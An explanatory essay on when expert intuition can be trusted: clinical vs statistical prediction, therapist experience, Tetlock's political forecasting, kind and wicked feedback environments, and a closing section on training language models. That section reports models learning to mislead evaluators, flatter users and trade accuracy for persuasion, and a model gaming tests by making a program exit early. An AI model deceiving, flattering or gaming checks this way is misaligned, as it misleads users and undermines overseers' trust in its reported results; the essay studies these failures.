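Over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists about 45 per cent. The psychiatrists' score may be too high, because the staff who met to judge the outcomes probably had some idea of what the psychiatrists had predicted. Many items on the scale were psychiatric impressions, including whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", so psychiatrists were apparently observing something useful but combining their observations badly.

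Extra information doesn't necessarily help either. In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers as well as a personality inventory, further tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They were as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men.

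By 1954, there were about 20 such comparisons, which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every study but one, and a later correction to that study's statistics made it a tie. Meehl practised psychotherapy himself, and in a presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association he said he believed that a clinician had certain powers nothing else could duplicate, because clinician and client are the same sort of organism. But he didn't expect those powers to appear in "straight prediction". This distinction is close to what Kahneman and Klein later called fractionated expertise.

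The book alarmed clinicians and prompted many more studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 of them, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violations and job success. The mechanical method was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that 63 studies favoured the mechanical method, 65 showed no real difference and 8 favoured the clinicians. (An earlier count by Grove and Meehl, from the same project, was 64, 64 and 8.) For a study to favour one method, that method had to be right in, say, 60 per cent of cases when the other was right in 50 per cent, or its predictions had to correlate with outcomes at 0.57 when the other's correlated at 0.50.

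How bad this is for clinicians depends on how one counts the ties. Grove and Meehl award them to the formula because it is usually cheaper, which makes sense for a hospital deciding what to pay for. But for someone deciding whether to believe a clinician, a tie means that the clinician was about as accurate as the best available alternative. Counted that way, clinicians did about as well as the formula or better in 73 of the 136 studies. Luck still can't explain the formula's lead in the 71 studies that had a winner. If the two methods were equally accurate and each of those studies were an independent coin toss, the chance of clinicians winning 8 or fewer would be far below one in a billion.

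In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have more. This bias in the clinicians' favor makes the formula's wins more convincing and the clinicians' wins less so. One of the project's main aims was to find a field or a type of clinician with a real advantage, but Grove and Meehl found nothing that the 8 exceptions had in common. They attributed the exceptions to sampling error and the clinicians' extra information.

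They also left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula had to answer every time. This was fair, because the clinicians could have skipped the hard cases. But the 136 studies therefore provide little evidence about whether clinicians know which cases to skip, an ability Klein considers a mark of genuine expertise. The project also excluded outcomes that don't concern people, such as the weather, so its results don't apply to the weather forecasters whom Kahneman and Klein admire.

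When a formula and a psychiatrist disagree about a prisoner, a parole board can't follow both. It still has to combine the facts in the file somehow, so the common reply that good clinicians use both methods doesn't solve its problem. Grove and Meehl do agree that researchers should get ideas wherever they can.

### What experience adds

Clinicians with more practice do slightly better, as we would expect if clinicians lose because they have too little practice. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians who made judgments about diagnosis, prognosis, treatment and similar matters. Clinicians with more training or clinical experience were more accurate, with an effect size $d$ of 0.12, which means that the two groups' averages differed by 0.12 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly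 chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one about 53 times in 100.

Spengler and colleagues describe the same result as almost a 13 per cent increase in accuracy, which sounds much larger. The figure probably comes from a standard conversion of effect sizes into success rates. A $d$ of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of 0.06, which the conversion expresses as success rates of 53 and 47 per cent, and 53 is almost 13 per cent more than 47. If so, the 13 per cent is a relative increase, and experience would not take a clinician from being right 50 per cent of the time to 63 per cent.

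In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues followed the same therapists over time, which avoids comparing veterans with novices, who differ in more than experience. They used records of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients from a large American university's counselling centre. Before each session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. The data covered an average of 4.7 years per therapist, and almost 18 years for one of them.

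The therapy worked about as well as in clinical trials. Patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations between their first and last questionnaires, but this improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for every year of a therapist's experience. That decline is tiny, equivalent to one fewer success a year among 148 patients. It remained when Goldberg and colleagues controlled for how ill the patients were, how long they stayed and how many patients each therapist had. Experienced therapists did have slightly fewer patients drop out in the first two sessions.

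Goldberg and colleagues point out that some therapists improved, since 67 of the 170 had results that rose over time. This is only weak evidence of learning, because half of the therapists had treated 19 patients or fewer in the data. A trend fitted to one therapist's results is therefore mostly noise, and noise alone would make about half of the trends rise. The statistical model did detect real differences in how therapists changed, but these explained very little of how patients fared. In 2022, Germer and colleagues repeated the analysis on other data and found largely no association between experience and outcome. It is safer to conclude that therapists don't improve with experience than that they get worse.

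The result fits poorly with a simple version of the feedback condition, because these therapists could see their patients' scores at every session. But they could use the scores as they liked, and a therapist can see from a score that a patient is doing badly without learning which of the therapist's remarks was to blame. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that improvement takes deliberate work on identified errors, which ordinary practice rarely includes. They cite other research showing that therapists overestimate their effectiveness and fail to recognise cases that are going wrong.

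Treating patients is also a different skill from predicting what will happen to them, so this study can't replace the one by Spengler and colleagues, though their results are consistent. Something similar may hold for physicians. *Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* found only one study, 2 per cent of those reviewed, in which doctors with more years in practice did better on every outcome measured. It also suggests that longer-serving doctors may be at risk of giving worse care. This could be partly because they trained longer ago and still apply outdated standards, even if they do so skilfully.

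### Where formulas win

Kahneman and Klein think people are wrong to cite these comparisons as proof that clinicians are inept. They think formulas outperform people for different reasons when validity is low and when it is very high.

Weak cues are hard to find. If a cue has a correlation of 0.5 with an outcome, an investigator needs about 29 cases for an 80 per cent chance of telling it from noise with the usual statistical test. If the correlation is 0.1, the investigator needs about 780. A researcher with the parole board's files has enough cases to find the weaker cue, but a therapist with 19 patients has far too few, and her memory of them is less reliable than written records.

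People also fail to use weak cues in the same way each time. Given the same case twice, they often reach different conclusions. Suppose a clinician has somehow arrived at exactly the formula's rule, which correlates with outcomes at $\rho$, but applies it with random variation, so that her predictions correlate with the rule's at $c$. If the variation has nothing to do with the outcomes, her own accuracy is

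$$r = c\,\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.57$ and $c = 0.88$, her accuracy is 0.50. Grove and colleagues counted the gap between 0.57 and 0.50 as a decisive win for the formula. A clinician could therefore lose to the formula even if she knows everything in it. Kahneman and Klein cite a large meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which consistency explained much of the formulas' advantage. Statistical models fitted to an expert's own judgments also tend to beat the expert because they are more consistent.

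Meehl also blamed clinicians for ignoring base rates, or how common an outcome is overall. Suppose 5 per cent of a clinic's patients will attempt suicide, and a warning sign is present in 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients, 40 with the sign will make an attempt and 190 with the sign will not. The sign raises a patient's estimated risk from 5 to 17 per cent, but a clinician who predicts an attempt whenever the sign is present will be wrong about five times out of six. Even the best formula can't avoid most of those errors, and can only keep the estimate at 17 per cent when a vivid case would tempt a person to say 60.

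When validity is very high, the problem is instead that people occasionally stop paying attention. If a signal always shows correctly whether the track ahead is clear, anyone can learn to read it, and people and machines are both nearly perfect. Machines do better only because of people's rare lapses, so an automatic train may replace a driver who understood the job completely.

Kahneman and Klein see a role for experts between these extremes. Building a formula is also practical only when someone knows which variables to include, has a reliable measure of success and a body of similar cases, and expects conditions to stay the same long enough to make the work worthwhile. A fire in an unfamiliar factory doesn't meet these requirements, but consumer loans do, and lenders have largely replaced loan officers with algorithms.

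Kahneman and Klein stress that the clinical studies contain no case where clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the algorithm used. The studies show people failing to use many weak cues, which doesn't contradict Klein's evidence that nurses and firefighters find strong ones. But the studies don't rule out that clinicians sometimes miss strong cues, because researchers compared total scores and mostly didn't check which cues each clinician used. Grove and Meehl admit that nobody knows how many of Burgess's 21 factors the psychiatrists considered.

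Wittman's results also fit badly with the idea that formulas beat experts because validity is low. The scale was right about 81 per cent of the patients, across five possible outcomes, which suggests that the 30 cues were quite informative together, though each may have been weak on its own. Validity depends on the best use of all the cues, so an environment can have fairly high validity without containing any single cue that a person would notice. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one old study with figures read off a graph. But if such environments are common, Kahneman and Klein's claim that "humans will find" the valid cues holds for a cue like a spongy roof but not for a pattern spread thinly over 30 items.

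### Tetlock's experts

Kahneman and Klein call long-range political forecasting, along with predicting the price of individual shares, a zero-validity environment "to a good approximation". They cite Philip Tetlock's study as evidence, but his own account in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is more complicated than their comparison of experts with newspaper readers suggests.

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Starting in the 1980s, he asked them questions with three possible answers, usually that something, such as a country's defence spending, would rise, fall or stay within its recent range. The experts assigned a probability to each answer, and gave more than 80,000 probabilities in total.

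He scored them in two ways. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent of them happen. Discrimination is how far a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

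Tetlock compared the specialists with several rivals:

- "dilettantes", who were experts answering questions outside their own field;
- Berkeley undergraduates, who had read a short briefing on each subject;
- an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which amounts to giving all three answers the same probability;
- simple rules that predicted the base rate or the continuation of a recent trend.

The specialists predicted clearly better than the undergraduates, hardly better than the dilettantes, and worse than the simple rules. So the "newspaper readers" whom the specialists failed to outdo were mostly highly educated professionals who followed the news. Political knowledge improved predictions, but only up to about the level of a well-informed outsider.

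Accuracy also varied with the experts' style of thinking. Those who explained everything by one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. Tetlock called the first group hedgehogs and the second foxes, after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions within their own specialty, where they presumably had the most material for a confident story.

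The success of the simple rules counts against the phrase "zero-validity", because a rule can't keep beating chance without some valid cue. The rules may work only because most things in politics go on much as before, but that is still a regularity, and experts whose job is to notice change seem to have underrated it.

The experts' accuracy also depended on how far ahead they looked, which a single verdict on political forecasting would obscure. Tetlock says in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, that they beat chance most easily on questions about the next year and that their accuracy fell close to chance three to five years out.

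### Months instead of years

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, tested shorter-term forecasts. It was an entry in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone or a leader would lose office by a given date. Most forecasts covered periods of between one month and one year. Volunteers could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed.

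The project used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be written as

$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability of "yes" and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, and someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took under an hour and taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. It improved accuracy by around 10 per cent. In the first year, teams were about 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone.

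Selecting the best forecasters helped more. After each year the project took the top 2 per cent, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together. If their scores had been luck, only about 2 per cent of them would have reached the top group again, as with the coin-tossing traders, but about 70 per cent did. That figure slightly overstates their individual skill, because by then they had unusually good teammates, but chance can't explain a rate that high. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

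The results show that political questions with horizons of months have substantial validity, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone's political intuition can be trusted. Superforecasters worked deliberately. They looked things up, broke questions into parts, argued with their teammates and revised their numbers repeatedly. They also received a score on each question within months, which Tetlock's earlier experts had mostly lacked.

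### Was "zero-validity" too strong?

The Good Judgment Project's results plainly contradict the claim that political events can't be forecast, at least for questions about the next few months. Kahneman and Klein didn't make that claim, though some people quote them as if they had. They wrote only about long-term forecasts, two years before the tournament began.

There is less evidence on forecasts that look many years ahead, because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about two slow-changing subjects, over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would move.

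One explanation is that a nuclear weapons programme takes decades, needs facilities that are hard to hide, and is open only to states with the money and a motive. A specialist in 1988 could observe much of this. Borders often move when a government collapses, and in 1988 hardly anybody expected the Soviet Union to collapse within three years. This explanation was made after the fact, and with only two subjects it could easily be wrong. But the nuclear result still shows that a long horizon doesn't by itself reduce validity to zero.

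"Zero-validity" was therefore too strong a term even for long-range politics, if it means that no observable cue has any bearing on the outcome. It is still about right as a warning about the typical confident forecast of where a country will be in ten years. The argument about Hitler, Stalin and Mao applies to questions whose answers depend on one person or one accident, and much less to questions about slow processes already under way, such as the ageing of a population.

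### Machine forecasters

Language models offer another way to measure validity without relying on the experts' own record. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench puts the same questions to models and people before anybody knows the answers, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. That is roughly the difference between always giving the right answer a probability of 72 per cent and always giving it 68. On the trend at the time, the institute expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus, a forecasting website, also found that its professional forecasters did clearly better than AI systems in its tournament for the second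 quarter of 2025.

GPT-4.5 dates from February 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed it, so machines can forecast at least as well as these scores show. The questions also have at least as much validity as the scores show. Both scores are far below the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50 per cent, although part of that margin comes from questions on which the base rate alone is a good guide. If a model does better than the superforecasters on new questions, those questions had more validity than the superforecasters could use, much as Wittman's patients were more predictable than the psychiatrists' record suggested. If models and people instead stopped improving at about the same score, that would suggest a limit in the environment, though both might be overlooking the same cues.

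ForecastBench began in 2024, so its results so far cover events days or months ahead. A good score on it doesn't justify trusting a model's forecasts for 2050, just as a therapist's intuition about the current session doesn't justify trusting her forecast of the patient's next ten years.

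## When does feedback teach a false intuition?

The therapists whom Goldberg and colleagues followed had feedback at every session and still didn't improve on average. Feedback has four common faults:

- It comes late. A manager who hires one person a month, and needs two years to judge each of them, makes 24 choices before learning anything from the first.
- It is ambiguous. A patient recovers, and the doctor can't tell whether the drug worked or the illness had simply run its course.
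- It covers only some cases. An employer watches the people she hired and never sees how the others would have done.
- The judge's own action causes it. A teacher expects little of a pupil, spends less time on him, and then finds that his marks are poor.

Delay and ambiguity mainly make learning slower. Suppose a cue correlates at 0.5 with an outcome that happens half the time, and the learner's reports of the outcome are wrong at random in 30 per cent of cases. The correlation the learner can observe shrinks to $0.5 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.3) = 0.2$, and the number of cases needed to notice the cue rises from about 29 to about 194. The reports still point the right way, so a patient learner gets there in the end. (This assumes the errors are random. Someone who counts every unclear outcome as a success will learn something false.)

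When the feedback always omits the same kind of case, or when the learner's own actions produce the outcome, more cases only make the learner surer of the same mistake.

### The physician who spread typhoid

The medical writer Lewis Thomas described a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for recognising typhoid fever before its symptoms were plain. The physician believed that the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions. The patients he picked out did fall ill, but he was infecting them himself because he did not wash his hands between examinations.

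The psychologist Robin Hogarth borrowed the story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked environment, and Kahneman and Klein call it his most compelling example. It is only an anecdote, and the claim that the doctor was "invariably" right sounds exaggerated, but the logic doesn't depend on the details.

The physician's forecasts would have correlated very highly with his patients' later health, so by a purely statistical measure his examination was an excellent guide. He was wrong about why they were accurate, and he could have discovered this only by making some forecasts without touching anyone. A good record therefore doesn't prove that a judge has learned to read a situation, because the record might not hold up if the judge had no effect on the outcome.

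### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth originally called an environment wicked if its feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and kind if its feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly tied to the judgments that led to it. *Is teaching a wicked game*, a post on the education blog Learning Spy, quotes his contrast between a meteorologist and an emergency room physician. Both know a great deal, but the meteorologist soon finds out whether her forecast was right, while the physician has to decide quickly and often never hears what became of a patient who went home or moved to another ward.

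Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later gave a more exact account in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They distinguish the setting where a person learns from the target setting where the person applies what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from chance variation, and wicked if it differs systematically. Their example is a personnel manager who learns from past applicants how test scores relate to job performance, then uses the test on new applicants.

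| How L compares with T | What happens to the manager | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| Match apart from chance | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| L lacks part of T | The manager never hires low scorers, so never sees them work | Wicked |
| T lacks part of L | High scorers stop applying, and the manager doesn't notice | Wicked |
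| Partial overlap | The firm gives its hires excellent mentors, which raises their performance | Wicked |
| Nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on the work | Wicked |

A kind environment can still be hard to predict, and Hogarth and colleagues accept that someone in a very noisy one may predict worse than someone in a wicked environment. A share trader, for example, learns the exact result of each trade within minutes, but the cues available beforehand have low validity. A nurse has the opposite problem if she sees real signs of infection in newborns but her ward transfers every sick infant to another hospital before the test results arrive.

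The table doesn't entirely separate the validity of a cue from the quality of the feedback. Physical appearance would be a useless guide to performance however good the manager's feedback was, and good feedback would reveal this. So the last row describes an invalid cue more than a fault in the feedback. The row about high scorers who no longer apply also describes a milder problem than the word "wicked" suggests. A score that meant good work before presumably still does, so the manager can still predict each candidate's performance correctly. His only mistake is expecting as many strong candidates as before.

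Most people assume that the two settings match. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, suggest that one reason is that much learning is tacit, and people rarely examine the conditions in which it happened. Even a manager who knows that cases are missing may not know how to correct for them, because that depends on what the missing cases were like.

Some cases are missing because the learner chose not to collect them. Managers who try a new process, get a bad result and drop it will never see the later results that might have changed their minds. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. Because of it, undeserved pessimism about an option lasts much longer than undeserved optimism, since optimists try the option again and learn that they were wrong.

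### Twenty hires out of a hundred

Hogarth studied missing cases long before he called any environment wicked. In 1978, he and Hillel Einhorn asked why people stay confident in poor judgments. Their answer, summarised in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), was that a person can receive plenty of positive feedback despite having no ability to judge.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 70 of them would do the work well. The selector has no skill at all and might as well draw names from a hat. On average, the result is this:

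| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Rejected | 56 | 24 | 80 |

The selector sees only the top row, where 14 of his 20 hires are doing well, so he seems to be a good judge of people who makes occasional mistakes. The bottom row is evidence against his judgment, because the same share of the people he didn't hire would have succeeded, but he doesn't see this because they work somewhere else. He is also very unlikely to have a year bad enough to make him doubt himself. Even if he chooses at random, there is a more than 98% chance that at least half of his hires will succeed.

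Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this kind of situation. A simple version is easy to derive. Let $p$ be the share of applicants who would succeed, $s$ the share who get hired, and $\varphi$ the correlation between being hired and being someone who would succeed. Then the success rate among the hires is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{hired}) = p + \varphi \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-s)}{s}}.$$

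With $p = 0.7$ and $s = 0.2$, the success rate is about $0.70 + 0.92\,\varphi$. A selector with no skill succeeds 70 per cent of the time, one with a little skill ($\varphi = 0.1$) succeeds 79 per cent of the time, and one who is worse than chance ($\varphi = -0.1$) succeeds 61 per cent of the time. All three see mostly successes, so each can believe they are good at the job.

If the firm trains its new staff well enough to lift their success rate to 85 per cent, 17 of the 20 hires do well. Only 70 per cent of applicants in general would have succeeded, and the training accounts for the whole 15-point difference. But a selector who sensibly compares his record with that average might credit the difference to his own choices. By the formula, his record looks just like that of a selector with a correlation of 0.16 in a firm that trains nobody.

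The argument depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 100 applicants could do the job, a selector without skill would see about two successes and 18 failures, and he would probably start to wonder about his judgment. A publisher who rejects nearly everything and still loses money on most of what he publishes doesn't get the hiring manager's flattering feedback. Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to be overconfident, but not everyone who selects works under those conditions.

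They also suggest why the missing row is easy to overlook. People tend to remember how many times something happened rather than the proportion of times it happened. A selector may remember that fourteen of his hires turned out well, but to treat that as evidence of skill, he also has to think about the cases where he saw no outcome.

Someone who understands the problem can test their intuition with an experiment. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They do tip well, perhaps because of the service. To test his hunches, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and he would lose money if the hunches were right. An employer would have to hire some rejected applicants at random. This is expensive, and a small trial wouldn't show much. To tell the 79 per cent selector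 from chance with reasonable reliability, a firm would need about 360 of his choices and 360 random hires. Most selectors will never have that many, so it isn't surprising that they keep their illusions.

### Comparing experts by their feedback

If feedback matters as much as these arguments imply, people who get good feedback should judge better than people who don't. This is hard to test because professions with good feedback often also have valid cues.

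Weather forecasters are the usual success story. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1981 review for the US Office of Naval Research, Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips concluded that forecasters, who typically have years of practice in stating probabilities, "are quite well calibrated".

Physicians at an outpatient clinic did much worse when they estimated the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 people with a cough, according to *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981). Their highest estimates were around 88 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent of the patients given those estimates had pneumonia.

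Low validity can't explain that gap, because the physicians could have stayed well calibrated by quoting the base rate, even if their cues were worthless. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead also report that the physicians were sensitive to differences in how much each symptom meant. They ranked patients in roughly the right order but gave the wrong probabilities. The feedback explanation fits this rather well, because a weather forecaster states a probability every day and sees the next day whether it rained, while a physician rarely writes one down and may never learn whether a patient who got better on antibiotics had pneumonia.

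Physicians' overconfidence in diagnosing pneumonia doesn't prove that feedback taught them a false intuition. Overlooking a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering a needless X-ray, so a physician may state a high probability out of caution. People are also overconfident in judgments they have had no professional training in. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53 per cent of the time, and in experiments of this kind people were typically 65 to 70 per cent confident when they were right about half the time. Perhaps the physicians started out as overconfident as everyone else and poor feedback failed to correct them, which is a different fault from teaching them something false.

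Validity can also differ within one profession and one disease. In 1991, Tape and colleagues studied how physicians in three American states judged pneumonia. The Brunswik Society (2022), a group of judgment researchers, cites their study to show that one has to examine how predictable the environment is and how valid its cues are. If pneumonia is easier to recognise in one state's patients than in another's, physicians in the first state will be more accurate without being more skilled, and nobody should credit their feedback for the difference.

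Fund managers allow a tighter comparison, because the same person makes two kinds of decision about the same shares. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2023) examined 783 institutional portfolios, averaging about \$573 million, from 2000 to 2016. It compared each purchase with buying another share at random, and each sale with selling another share from the portfolio at random. The purchases beat the random alternative by more than one percentage point a year, while the sales did worse than it by between half a point and one point.

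Low validity can't explain why the managers' sales did reliably worse than random ones. If nothing predicted share prices, the two would have performed the same on average, so the managers must have been following some rule that was wrong. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues found that they were much more likely to sell shares whose price had recently risen or fallen a lot than shares whose price had moved less. The feedback explanation is that managers follow the shares they own, but the shares they sell disappear from their reports, so they see how their purchases turn out without seeing what they gave up by selling.

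Akepanidtaworn and colleagues put more weight on attention than on missing feedback. Managers think hard about what to buy and often sell just to raise cash for it. Their sales went much better when the company had just announced its earnings, which gave them fresh information. This suggests that they could judge sales when they tried, which missing feedback alone doesn't explain. The two explanations are compatible, because managers who saw what careless selling cost them would have a reason to take more care. These managers may not be typical, because the data came from a firm that analyses portfolios for its clients. But their success at buying seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's view that predicting individual shares is almost hopeless.

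A third comparison concerns how strongly practice is related to performance. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, combined 88 studies with more than 11,000 participants and sorted activities by how predictable the task is. Differences in practice accounted for 24 per cent of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. These percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.49, 0.35 and 0.20.

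This is good evidence for the validity condition but very little evidence about feedback. A runner has a predictable task and a stopwatch, while an aircrew in an emergency has neither predictability nor repetition, so the figures don't show whether predictability or feedback limits what practice achieves. Many of the studies also asked people to recall how much they had practised, sometimes over decades, which adds error.

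Unlike these comparisons, experiments can keep the problem the same and change only the experience. Hogarth and Soyer took probability problems that people usually get wrong and let participants watch simulated outcomes, one after another, before answering. Hogarth and colleagues report that the answers were then quite accurate and that participants were confident in them. The problem's validity was the same with and without the simulation, so the improvement must have come from the experience. However, these were short puzzles with known answers, and whoever programs such a simulation must already know how the outcomes arise. Nobody can build one for the applicants a firm rejected without first finding out how they would have done.

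### Learning from approval

Developers train many language models on human approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the first model receives a reward for answers that the second scores highly. This feedback is excellent in speed and clarity, because each answer gets a number almost at once. But the number estimates whether a person would like the answer, and people can like an answer that is false.

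If evaluators approve 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, a model that is correct 60 per cent of the time has an approval rate of $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58$ per cent. If the model then learns to write so convincingly that evaluators approve 40 per cent of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 70 per cent, though its accuracy hasn't changed. To reach 70 per cent through accuracy alone, it would have to be correct 75 per cent of the time. Training rewards both improvements equally, and becoming more convincing may well be easier than becoming more accurate.

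In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval in reading comprehension and programming, with evaluators who had limited time to check each answer. Training raised approval without making the answers more correct, and evaluators became more likely to accept wrong ones. Those models are now old, and the experiment is more useful as an early demonstration that this can happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

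Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27 per cent more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The models were deliberately trained to persuade, so the study doesn't show that ordinary approval training has the same effect. It does show that a model can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate, so a listener's change of mind is a poor sign that the speaker was right.

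Flattery is another way to win approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants who talked to flattering models about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, so training on their ratings would encourage more flattery.

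OpenAI made this mistake in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together they had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

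Sometimes slower feedback is better. *RLHS*, by Liang and colleagues (2025), compares two ways to train a model that gives advice, for example to shoppers. In one, evaluators rate the advice immediately, so they have to guess how well it will serve them. The model then learns to make products sound better than they are. In the other, evaluators first see a simulation of what happens next, such as a customer finding that the product lacks a feature she wanted, and then rate the advice. Models trained this way served users better. Other models played the evaluators in most of the training, so this was not a test with real customers and real purchases. Still, it gives some reason to doubt Kahneman and Klein's requirement that feedback be rapid, because an immediate rating based on a guess can train a model worse than a later rating that takes the outcome into account.

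### When the tests are wrong

Feedback can also mislead in programming. A computer can run the code and check what it does, but someone has to write the checks, and they can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with automatic tests used to check a model's solution. Developers long used it as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

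The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI looked at, not to all 500. These were the ones that models kept failing, and a broken test is one reason models would keep failing. But even if every other problem were sound, the roughly 82 faulty ones would make up 16 per cent of the set.

Developers use SWE-bench Verified to measure models, but they also train models on similar tests. Whether a faulty test teaches something false depends on which correct solutions it rejects. Suppose a model could learn either to solve problems in its own way, which is right 80 per cent of the time, or to imitate how the original programmers would have written the code, which is right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the tests never pass a wrong solution. If they reject half of all correct solutions at random, the pass rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and training still favours the better habit,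 but more slowly. If they reject half of the correct solutions written in an unexpected way and none of those that resemble the original, the pass rates are 40 and 60 per cent, and training favours the worse habit.

A model's output can match the original most closely when the model has memorized it. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the benchmark's problems, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

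Tests can also pass a program that doesn't work. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to make a program quit before all the tests had run, which counted as a pass. Like the physician with the unwashed hands, the model was itself causing the result that was taken as evidence of its skill. A second model could catch the trick by reading the first one's written reasoning, where the first model often stated what it was about to do.

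## What is gained and lost when a model is trained to copy an expert?

Some experts rarely learn how their cases turned out. A psychologist at a suicide prevention centre judges how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but seldom hears what happened to them. Nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes either, because there is no record of them. Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested a method for improving predictions like these using only the predictions themselves.

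Judgmental bootstrapping means fitting a statistical model to an expert's own judgments and then using the model in the expert's place. In 1923, Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested something like it for corn judges. In 1961, Yntema and Torgerson wrote that "precomputed judgments" might sometimes be better than those a person would make case by case. Bootstrapping is a very simple form of distillation, with the expert as the target and the model as the student. The model's weights depend only on what the expert said, not on whether the expert was right.

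### Twenty-nine clinicians and their copies

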